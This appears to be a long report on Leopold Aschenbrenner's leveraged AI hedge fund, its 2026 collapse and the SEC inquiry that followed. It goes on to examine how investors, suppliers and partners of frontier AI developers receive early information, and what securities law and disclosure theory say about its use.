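The claimed advantage lay more in understanding AI than in knowing secrets. In a note to the essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that it drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken common wisdom inside the leading companies and packaged it well. If so, anyone could have read that wisdom online for free since June 2024 and, if persuaded, bought the same kinds of shares as he did.

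### From essay to fund

Aschenbrenner announced the fund when he published the essay. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, a long-standing AI forecaster, became director of research. The fund started trading late in 2024 with about $225 million, according to *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026), a blog post by the options-data company SpotGamma.

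Aschenbrenner told one investor that AGI would affect the whole economy so strongly that only the largest and most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of it. He therefore bought mostly listed shares in chip makers, data-centre companies and power suppliers, rather than the start-up stakes that funds betting on new technology usually buy. He also shorted companies in industries he expected AI to hurt, and later added private stakes, the largest in Anthropic.

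Aschenbrenner made his name with a trade in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares plunged after the release of DeepSeek R1. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, judged the fall an overreaction, and bought. Another large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." Duncan has an interest in the fund's reputation, and nobody has published how much the purchases earned. The trade didn't need confidential information, because both the model and the fall in prices were public.

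The fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 returned about 6 percent. By October it managed more than $1.5 billion. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that filings released in February 2026 listed about $5.5 billion of US holdings. The largest was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. Others included CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and several Bitcoin miners whose sites already had the large electricity supplies that AI needs. Aschenbrenner seemed to be betting that shortages of electricity and computing capacity would hold AI back more than a shortage of good models would. The filings leave out short positions and foreign shares, so outsiders saw only part of the strategy.

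The fund's gains then grew much larger. The Free Press (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the fund had risen 1,000 percent since it opened, and 270 percent in the first five months of 2026. The later figures come from press reports of the fund's letters to investors.

| Period | Return |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% |
| January to May 2026 | +270% |
| First half of 2026 | +439% |
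| July 2026 | −67% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

These figures are consistent with each other. A gain of 439 percent turns $100 into $539, and a loss of 65 percent then leaves about $189. They also imply that the fund rose by more than 45 percent in June 2026, a month before it nearly failed.

### How borrowing magnifies a loss

Borrowed money amplified the 2026 gains. Suppose a fund has $100 from its investors, borrows another $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall 20 percent, they are worth $320. The fund still owes $300, so its investors have $20 left and have lost 80 percent. In general, a fund that borrows b dollars for each dollar of its own loses

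loss on capital = (1 + b) × fall in price.

Here b is 3, so the investors' percentage loss is four times the percentage fall, and a 25 percent fall loses all their money. A 20 percent rise would have turned their $100 into $180, before interest.

Lenders usually act well before a fund's own capital is gone. They require that capital to stay above a set share of the fund's holdings, and if it falls below that, they issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. In the example, the fund's capital has fallen from 25 percent of its holdings ($100 of $400) to about 6 percent ($20 of $320). If the lenders insist on 25 percent, the fund can hold only $80 of shares with its $20, and without spare cash it must sell the other $240.

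If the shares then recover completely, the remaining $80 of shares grows to $100, the fund repays its last $60 of debt, and its investors have $40. They have lost 60 percent on shares that are back where they started, while someone who bought them without borrowing has lost nothing. Selling in a hurry makes this worse. If buyers would take the $240 of shares only at a 10 percent discount, the sale would cost the fund $24, which is more than the $20 it had left after subtracting its debt.

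### The collapse of July 2026

By July 2026 the fund had concentrated its bets on memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix, SanDisk and Micron, and on data-centre companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital.

That month investors began to doubt that the huge spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002, and SpotGamma put the falls in the fund's core holdings at between 27 and 54 percent. The fund also lost on its short positions, which should have cushioned the fall. Aschenbrenner had shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, expecting AI to take their business, but according to The Free Press, software shares rose in the last two weeks of July by about as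 much as the AI shares fell. Owning AI infrastructure and shorting software turned out to be much the same bet, since both made money when investors became more excited about AI and lost money when they became less so.

Other traders also knew roughly what the fund owned, because investors had spent months studying its public filings in order to buy the same shares. When prices fell, rivals shorted those shares, betting that the fund would have to sell, Roytburg reports. Banks issued margin calls and the fund sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further and led to more margin calls. Aschenbrenner later told investors that this was like a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", as Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the fund had made itself vulnerable by borrowing so much against so few kinds of company.

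By Wednesday 29 July Aschenbrenner was trying to sell whatever he could. He offered private stakes, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, to the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, but the sale did not go through. Ken Griffin, who runs the much larger hedge fund Citadel, had heard that somebody was in trouble. According to Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen, also for Reuters, he and his senior staff stayed up all night working out what the fund held and how easily they could resell it. Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of the listed shares at more than 10 percent below their market price. A 10 percent discount on the fund's whole portfolio of listed shares, which Reuters put at $16 billion, would be $1.6 billion.

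The fund repaid its lenders and survived with about $10 billion, including the Anthropic stake. Its peak size is less certain. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal and CNBC put it at $45 billion and the New York Times at more than $30 billion, with tens of billions more in loans. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) compares the episode to the 2021 failure of Archegos, another investment firm that made concentrated bets with borrowed money. Unlike Aschenbrenner's lenders, Archegos's banks lost billions.

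In his letter that Thursday, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund was down 67 percent for the month but still up 80 percent for the year. The monthly loss was smaller than you would expect from the reported borrowing. A fund that borrowed three dollars for every dollar of its own and held on through a 30 percent fall would have lost everything. So probably either the reported ratio applied only to part of the portfolio, or the fund had sold a lot as prices fell.

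### The inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission

In August 2026 the SEC sent subpoenas to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. Dina reports that the SEC asked for the timing of the fund's trades and the fund's communications with lenders about borrowing, and told the banks to preserve any information they held on the firm. News reports about the requests didn't mention confidential information from AI companies.

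As of 26 August the SEC had accused nobody of wrongdoing. Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) points out that an inquiry doesn't mean a particular firm is under investigation, and that it can end without any action. The fund replied that regulators could be expected to look closely at any well-known fund with very large gains or losses, and that it would cooperate fully.

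### Rebuilding

Aschenbrenner started investing again almost at once. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund had made a new $400 million bet by 6 August. On 30 September it held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, along with smaller stakes in former Bitcoin miners and options on some of the stocks it had previously favoured. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that SharonAI's shares then fell 58 percent in October. If the fund still held all of its shares, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5 percent of its $10 billion. The filing lists only what the fund owned on 30 September, so it may have sold shares before the price fell.

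The fund lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter, slightly less than it had lost in July alone, so it must have gained about 5 percent over August and September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) notes that the figures end before the October fall.

In November the Financial Times reported that Aschenbrenner was talking to banks and investors about a relaunch, known informally as "Situational Awareness 2.0". According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), which relays the story, he was considering borrowing again and raising more money in 2027, but had not decided on either. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after the July crisis. Aschenbrenner's firm had grown from eight employees to about 30.

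In a letter of more than 160 pages dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had suspended short selling, wasn't taking new money for now and was hiring a chief risk officer. It might borrow again one day, but less than before. He promised "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". If anything, his views on AI had become bolder. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that he expected most of today's companies to lose their value on the way to superintelligence, and that he was betting on Anthropic and robots and against Nvidia's continued dominance.

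The fund benefited from Anthropic's listing. It held an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic shares just before the offering, and on 2 December the shares closed 35 percent above the offering price. If Sequoia and Greenoaks had bought the $3.5 billion slice in July, the fund would have gained much less.

### Where the earlier returns came from

The fund's record before July 2026 could have come from public analysis, conversations with researchers, confidential facts, or luck and borrowing. At the time, though, it looked like good evidence that people close to AI research can make money from what they know.

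A good deal of evidence suggests that the fund relied on public analysis. Aschenbrenner published his reasoning in an essay before the fund began trading, and its holdings followed from that reasoning. A reader who believed that companies would soon be competing for chips and electricity would have looked for shares in chip makers and power suppliers. The DeepSeek purchases also fit, because he and Shulman were responding to a public model and acting on a view they had already explained. But the essay isn't a list of shares, and the fund hasn't published the further work that led from "AGI by 2027" to a maker of fuel cells.

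Aschenbrenner also knew many researchers well. In the essay he thanked Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led his team at OpenAI, and Sholto Douglas, a former roommate who now works at Anthropic. He later hosted happy hours for OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, Roytburg writes. In the summer of 2026 he married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Duncan described him and Shulman as insiders who had built an investment fund around their view. These contacts probably made him more confident in his forecasts, which would have helped when most investors were selling in January 2025. No public evidence links a particular conversation to a particular trade, and a general sense of how fast a field is moving is expertise, which anyone may lawfully use. A few weeks' notice of a new model also probably wouldn't have helped much with shares in a power company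 that the fund held for months.

No public evidence shows that the fund traded on confidential facts. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI months before the fund began trading, and much of what he knew about its next models, such as o1, would have become public by then. Plans for data centres several years ahead could have stayed useful for longer. Goldman reported that several researchers claimed he had told the head of the data company Scale AI how many AI chips OpenAI had, at a party while he still worked there. Two people said they had overheard it, and Aschenbrenner and the head of Scale AI both denied it through representatives. Even if the story is true, it is about sharing information before the fund existed, not trading on it. The July loss doesn't show whether the fund used confidential information, because someone with real secrets from an AI company could still have lost heavily on memory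 chips.

Borrowing clearly mattered a great deal, at least in 2026. If the fund had started the year with four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital and left the position alone, a rise of only about 110 percent in the shares would have produced a gain of 439 percent, ignoring interest and fees. Its actual debts in those months aren't public. The role of luck is harder to measure, because the fund's nearly 30 disclosed US holdings at the start of 2026 tended to rise and fall together, so its record is closer to one successful bet than to 30. The fund's Intel position supports the sceptics. Early in 2025 it disclosed about $459 million of options on Intel, whose shares jumped that summer after the US government and then Nvidia invested. A good forecast of AI capabilities wouldn't have predicted the government's investment.

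Public analysis, borrowed money and a rising market together seem enough to explain most of the returns. Measuring how much each contributed would require the fund's monthly positions and debts. The 47 percent gain in early 2025 is better evidence of skill than the 439 percent gain a year later because the earlier period included a real test in January, but six months is a short record.

### Being right about a trend and profiting from it

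Aschenbrenner was broadly right that AI would improve faster than most people expected, and it was still improving in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out. The fund lost money because investors changed their minds about what chip and data-centre companies were worth, which depends on how much customers will pay for AI and how much growth is already reflected in the share price. Many of the shares that Citadel bought had risen by the day after the sale, according to Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues, and any profit on them went to Citadel.

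The bet against software had a similar problem. AI may yet ruin many software companies, but even if that happens by 2028, a short seller would first have to withstand the losses from the 2026 recovery in software stocks.

How much to borrow is a separate decision from what to buy. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press about the rule "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for the size of bet that makes money grow fastest over many bets. For shares it is approximately

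holdings per dollar of capital = expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing ÷ variance of yearly returns.

Suppose a group of AI shares has a standard deviation of 50 percent a year, and so a variance of 0.25. Holding four dollars of these shares for every dollar of capital would then be right only for someone who expected them to beat the cost of borrowing by 100 percentage points a year. Anyone who expected less could get faster growth with less risk by borrowing less. Many investors use half the Kelly amount or less because their estimate of the expected return may be wrong. Someone who thinks a hundredfold gain is possible can easily arrive at a very high estimate.

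Without debt, the same portfolio would still have lost heavily in July, but no bank could have forced a sale. Holding on would also have been hard, since Nebius fell another 35 percent in October.

Investors' returns depended heavily on when they joined. Based on the reported figures, money invested when the fund opened had grown to between five and six times its original value by the end of September 2026, while money invested at the end of June had lost 65 percent. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street said July had left its stake flat for the year, although the fund itself was still up about 80 percent. One possible reason for the gap is that Jane Street had put in more money during the spring, when the fund's record looked best.

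## How investors and business partners get early information from AI companies

Aschenbrenner's fund mostly had to forecast what frontier developers would do next. Companies that finance or supply those developers can often ask them directly, because their contracts entitle them to confidential information. Most of this sharing is legal, and the law mainly restricts how recipients use the information.

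### Funding rounds and information rights

A private company can legally tell one investor much more than another. US securities law requires detailed public disclosure mainly from companies that list their shares or sell them to the public. The reasoning is that wealthy and professional investors who buy privately can bargain for the information they need. An investor putting in $5 billion may therefore get regular financial reports and a demonstration of an unreleased model, while a former employee with a few thousand shares may get almost no information. The ban on fraud still applies, so the company can't lie to a buyer or tell half-truths.

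Investors tend to hear most about future models when a company is raising money. In April 2023 TechCrunch published details of a presentation Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company planned a model called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the best AI of the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Readers of the slides learned little about the release date but a good deal about how much computing power Anthropic meant to buy, which was a reason to consider buying Nvidia shares.

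Whether an investor could lawfully have acted on such information before it leaked depends on what they had promised. Venture capital firms often refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement to hear a pitch, because they meet so many competing companies. Without such an agreement, or some other relationship of trust, prosecutors would struggle to prove misappropriation. Investors usually sign one before they see detailed accounts, but the information may still become public. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that Anthropic's investor documents reached the press before the company listed, and that a competitor's listing papers revealed Anthropic's largest known contract.

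Large shareholders usually have information rights, contract terms that require the company to send them financial statements and budgets. Standard US agreements give these rights to investors whose holdings are above a minimum size, let the company withhold information from investors who compete with it, and end the rights when the company goes public.

Confidential information is harder to protect when an investor backs two rival companies. In October 2024 OpenAI told investors in its latest funding round that it expected them not to fund its competitors, according to a report relayed by OODA Loop. Sam Altman later denied under oath that OpenAI had banned such investments. He said that investors who were still receiving confidential information would lose access to it if they made a "non-passive" investment in a competitor. That rule is milder than a ban, and investors who lost access would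 still know any product plans they had already seen. By February 2026 TechCrunch had counted at least a dozen OpenAI investors that also backed Anthropic.

### Board seats and observers

Directors owe a duty of loyalty to their company, and someone who sits on two boards owes it to both companies. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until he left the OpenAI board in March 2023. If he learned something at OpenAI that would have helped Microsoft, he couldn't share it without OpenAI's consent. Stepping out of a meeting would have kept him from hearing more, but he would still have had to advise Microsoft while knowing what he had already heard.

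A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but can't vote. Observers generally don't owe a director's duties, so the company relies on a contract to keep what they learn confidential. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that observers didn't share directors' liability for errors in a company's listing documents.

Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat under scrutiny from competition regulators. It probably lost little information by doing so. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which also promised regular meetings for its partners.

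According to Allocations, a company that sells services to private investors, court disclosures reported in early 2025 showed that Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seats or board observers. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A partner without a vote has less control over Anthropic but may still learn a lot as a supplier.

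### What cloud and chip suppliers learn

The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents for its study, and they did so until September 2024. Staff anonymized most of the evidence, so readers usually can't tell which company a finding concerns. At least one cloud company received weekly revenue trends and news about its partner's customers, and at least one got advance notice of important decisions. Several contracts gave cloud companies access to the developer's models or methods, and in at least one partnership engineers worked inside the other company. A respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

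One contract effectively prevented an AI developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, so the partner must have known about releases early enough to prepare for them. Another cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need for several years. Shlegeris's imaginary crystal ball covered 2.5 months, but he was thinking of everything an insider learns. The cloud company was interested in a narrow set of facts about chips and data centres, which take years to plan and build.

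Suppliers also learn things from billing a customer that no contract entitles them to know. Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue (roughly what OpenAI spends on delivering its services), according to accounts examined in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. A company that rents out that much of a customer's computing power can see how fast the customer is growing and can probably notice when a big training run starts, though it can't tell from the bills whether the model is any good.

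Microsoft has had contractual access to OpenAI's work. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on by itself. An October 2025 agreement set narrower terms for research, under which Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first. heise online's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules* reports that these research rights excluded model architectures, weights and fine-tuning code, while Microsoft's broader intellectual-property rights ran until 2032.

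Microsoft and OpenAI changed their deal again in April 2026, dropping a clause about AGI so that the arrangement now continues however far OpenAI's technology advances, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Microsoft's cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft also builds its own models, so its most valuable use of early access may be deciding which products to build and which to leave to OpenAI. Insider-trading law doesn't cover that kind of use, so OpenAI relies on its contract for protection.

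Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic, since each sells it computing power, owns part of it and makes competing models. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's computing capacity, and Amazon invested $5 billion with an option to invest up to $20 billion more (Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026)). The contracts that Anthropic published in October make some of its partners' money conditional on results. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. Google has to see Anthropic's revenue to judge whether it has met a target, and this probably gives Google more useful information about the business than an observer seat would.

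Chip contracts can also stay secret for months. Under a contract effective 31 March 2026, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips. Investors couldn't read the contract until 26 October. Broadcom staff who had seen it earlier knew how much Anthropic might owe and on what terms. If those terms were material to Broadcom's investors, the staff couldn't lawfully trade Broadcom shares until the terms were public.

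News about a private company can also matter to the shareholders of a listed company that owns part of it. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. An Amazon employee who knew the price of Anthropic's next funding round could have anticipated a gain like that before Amazon's other shareholders. Buying Amazon shares using that information would have breached the employee's duty to them.

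### Conflicts between supplying, investing and competing

The FTC's documents show that developers worried about what their partners might do with the information. One cloud company recorded that its partner felt a "competitive threat" from it, and another document discussed the risk that cloud companies would clone their partners' research. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Partners can also use what they know in dealings with governments. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, according to the headline of The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

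Some of these conflicts involve individuals. Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to a list shown in court in May 2026. He testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in (The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026)). But recusal couldn't stop him from knowing OpenAI's overall plans for computing and energy, which might help him decide what to invest in next.

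FTC staff said explicitly that they hadn't assessed whether anyone broke the law, so their report isn't a finding of wrongdoing. Britain's competition authority closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The report's evidence is also more than two years old. Developers have since added suppliers, which makes them less dependent on any one partner but increases the number of companies that get early information.

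*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the final prospectus that seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought $26.0 billion of its shares when it listed. By 2 December those shares were worth about $35 billion. Each supplier knew how much Anthropic had ordered from it, which is a good clue to how fast Anthropic expects to grow. But the profit is weak evidence that the suppliers knew more than other buyers, who had the prospectus, because the suppliers had agreed to pay whatever price the offering set and so risked paying a high one.

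### Project Glasswing

Some customers get early access to the model itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations pre-release access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start", so the partners' information advantage is deliberate.

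The public had known about Mythos since 26 March, when Fortune reported its existence after an accidental data leak and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April. The partners must have agreed to join before then, but it isn't clear how long before. After the announcement, their advantage was knowing details that the public didn't. A security company could work out which of its products a model like Mythos would make obsolete. A partner could also find a serious flaw in another company's software.

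Trading on knowledge of a security flaw isn't always illegal. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, which shorted St. Jude's shares before publishing the findings. The shares fell about 5 percent on the day of publication. MedSec had done its own research and owed St. Jude no duty of confidence. A Glasswing partner that traded on flaws it found with Mythos would be using access granted for defence, and would probably be misappropriating confidential information. Among the partners, JPMorganChase has to be especially careful because it trades securities on a huge scale. Banks normally deal with this by keeping confidential information away from their traders.

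The project has strong results in its favour. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. But checking and fixing the flaws was slower than finding them, so this count overstates how much safer the software had become. In June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

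Organisations outside the first group had reason to complain, particularly small cloud companies competing with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They benefited when the partners repaired software that everybody uses, but their own code had to wait.

### What changes when a company lists

Once a company's shares trade publicly, it can no longer brief favoured investors freely. The SEC (2000) adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") after companies had made a habit of giving analysts early news. The rule applies when a listed company, or someone speaking for it, discloses material nonpublic information about the company to certain outsiders, including brokers, investment advisers, funds, and shareholders who can be expected to trade on the news. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure is intentional, and promptly if it is accidental, usually within 24 hours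 of a senior official realising what has happened.

Suppose Anthropic's finance chief privately tells a pension fund that the next flagship model is three months late. In 2025 this would have been an ordinary conversation with an investor. Anthropic has been publicly listed since November 2026, so it would now have to disclose the delay to the public.

eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and bankers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The confidentiality agreement doesn't have to include a promise not to trade, according to SEC staff answers reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100*.

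The SEC alleged that in 2004 the investor Mark Cuban agreed to keep quiet about a share sale planned by the search company Mamma.com, then sold his own stake before the plan became public and avoided a loss of about $750,000. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2009, ruling that an agreement to keep information confidential isn't the same as an agreement not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. SEC Rule 10b5-2 treats a promise of confidentiality as enough to create a duty, but a company is safer getting written promises both to keep the information confidential and not to trade on it.

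Other gaps in Regulation FD matter more for AI. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to suppliers and customers, unless they also hold shares and can be expected to trade on what they hear, so a developer can tell a chip maker about a new model years ahead. It also covers only information about the company that is speaking. If Anthropic told a fund that it was about to drop a small supplier, Regulation FD wouldn't require Anthropic to publish the news if it was trivial for Anthropic, even if it was disastrous for the supplier. The fund could still be guilty of insider trading if it shorted the supplier's shares.

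Investors who read only one company's official filings can miss deals that the people who negotiated them know about. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus, although Akamai's own filings named Anthropic. The omission isn't necessarily improper, since each company decides what is material to its own shareholders, and a deal of this size matters far more to Akamai.

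### When staff sell private shares

Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on an exchange, so the company occasionally organises a tender offer, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares from many holders at a fixed price for a limited time. The company normally chooses the buyers, or buys the shares itself, and limits how much each person can sell. It often uses the price from the latest funding round.

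Early staff and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares in five years, according to figures from The Information cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI's staff received more than $9 billion of this in at least eight sales. That leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic's two sales, in May 2025 and early 2026. The estimate isn't split by year, so the total for 2026 is unclear. In June OpenAI was planning another tender offer at its March valuation of $730 billion. Anthropic's listing allowed much bigger sales. Staff and other early holders could sell 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price.

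Neither side of a tender offer knows everything. Staff know more about coming models, outside buyers may have seen detailed accounts, and the company knows both. Suppose the price is $100 and the shares are really worth $120 if the next model is good and $80 if it is poor, with equal chances. Half of the shares belong to staff who need cash and will sell anyway. The other half belong to staff who have seen the test results and will sell only if the model is poor. The buyers then get twice as many shares when the model is poor, and their average share is worth

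(0.5 × $120 + 1 × $80) ÷ 1.5 = $93.33.

The buyers lose $6.67 a share, even though $100 was a fair price based on public information. Limiting how much each person can sell reduces the loss, because it stops well-informed staff from selling all their shares.

The buyers have done very well so far. Anthropic's first sale valued the company at $58 billion, and its listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 26 times as much. The gain per share was smaller because Anthropic issued many new shares in between. Either most sellers didn't foresee this or they had other reasons to sell. Someone whose entire savings are in one company has a good reason to sell some shares even if they expect the price to rise.

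Rule 10b-5 covers these private sales, and Section 14(e) of the Securities Exchange Act also bans false statements and misleading omissions in tender offers, whether or not the company is listed. Related rules require an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, so staff have time to decide. Rule 14e-3, the strict ban on trading around a tender offer, covers information about the offer itself, so it wouldn't normally apply to what an engineer knows about a model. Buyers sometimes sign a statement accepting that the seller may know more than they do. This makes it harder for them to sue, but it can't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

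The risk to staff is greatest when the company is the buyer. The SEC sued the skin-care company Stiefel Laboratories in 2011 for buying shares back from employees at about $16,500 each without telling them it was negotiating to sell itself. After those buybacks, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay about $68,000 a share. An AI company that bought back shares while keeping an exceptional new model secret from most of its staff could face a similar claim. Anthropic opened Mythos to staff around the time of its second sale, so employees who had tried the model could take it into account when deciding whether to sell, but former employees couldn't.

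People who buy from existing shareholders outside these organised sales usually know the least. SmartAsset describes the private market in Anthropic's shares before its listing as limited, opaque and subject to the company's transfer restrictions. Many buyers held a stake in an investment vehicle that owned the shares and had no right to information from Anthropic.

### How much partners need to know

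Investors can't sensibly put billions of dollars into a company without seeing its accounts, and directors can't oversee safety without seeing test results. If investors were told only what the public is told, they would presumably demand cheaper shares to make up for the risk, or refuse to invest. Suppliers also have good reason to be told early, because a chip maker that learns what a model needs only when it is released will produce the right chip several years late.

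This defence doesn't cover everything that companies share. Google may need Anthropic's revenue to decide whether to release the next part of its funding, but a cloud company doesn't need the outputs of its partner's models to train its own. A developer with several suppliers to choose from could reasonably reply that it agreed to share them in return for cheap computing power, and that both sides had good lawyers. But the FTC noted that few companies could offer enough computing power in 2024, so developers may have accepted terms they would now refuse.

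Partners who test a model need access to it, but they usually don't need the developer's sales figures or its plans for the next year. A company can give each group only the information its work requires, and can keep the people who receive it separate from those who trade shares or build competing products. These barriers slow down joint engineering, and outsiders can't easily check that they work. No investor or partner of a frontier developer appears to have faced charges for trading on information from these channels. That might be because the barriers work, or because regulators struggle to tell a trade based on a confidential briefing from one based on the news.

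## How companies choose when to announce a capability and how to describe it

Investors and partners who hear about a model early lose their advantage once the company announces it publicly, and the company usually chooses when to do that and what to include. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, investors can sue over half-truths but not when a company has said nothing about a subject. A developer that publishes only its good test results may therefore take more legal risk than one that publishes none. In theory, though, investors should value a company less if it stays silent, even when the law allows it to.

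### Why silence should reveal bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a company with private information about quality would end up revealing it (Grossman, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*; Milgrom, *Good News and Bad News*). Suppose a new model's quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number and wants outsiders to think as highly of the model as possible. It can publish the number or stay silent, but it can't lie.

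If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume a quality of 50, the average. Any company with a model better than that would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that silent companies had models between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Companies with models between 25 and 50 would publish too, and the assumption would fall to 12.5. This would continue until only a company with the worst possible model had no reason to publish.

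The argument depends on outsiders knowing that the company has the number. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, the company has the information only with some probability, and a company without test results can't prove that it has none. If the company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has no result.

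Let t be the quality that outsiders assume when a company is silent. A company that knows its number publishes it only if it is above t. Silent companies are then of two types. With probability 1 − p the company knows nothing, and its average quality is 50. With probability p × t/100 it knows its quality and the number is below t, in which case the average is t/2. Outsiders' assumption has to match the average over both types:

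t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

The solution is

t = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

The company stays silent below about 49 when p = 0.1, so silence does it almost no harm. The threshold drops to about 41 at p = 0.5 and about 24 at p = 0.9. It falls to zero as p approaches 1, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result.

A leak can therefore force an announcement even if it reveals nothing about quality. Suppose a model scores 30. If outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that the company has test results, the company does better by staying silent. If press reports that training has finished raise that chance to 90 percent, the company does better by publishing the score. Reports about Spud probably put some of this pressure on OpenAI. When an unreleased model finds something that nobody outside expected, outsiders think it very unlikely that the company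 has such a result, so the company can wait.

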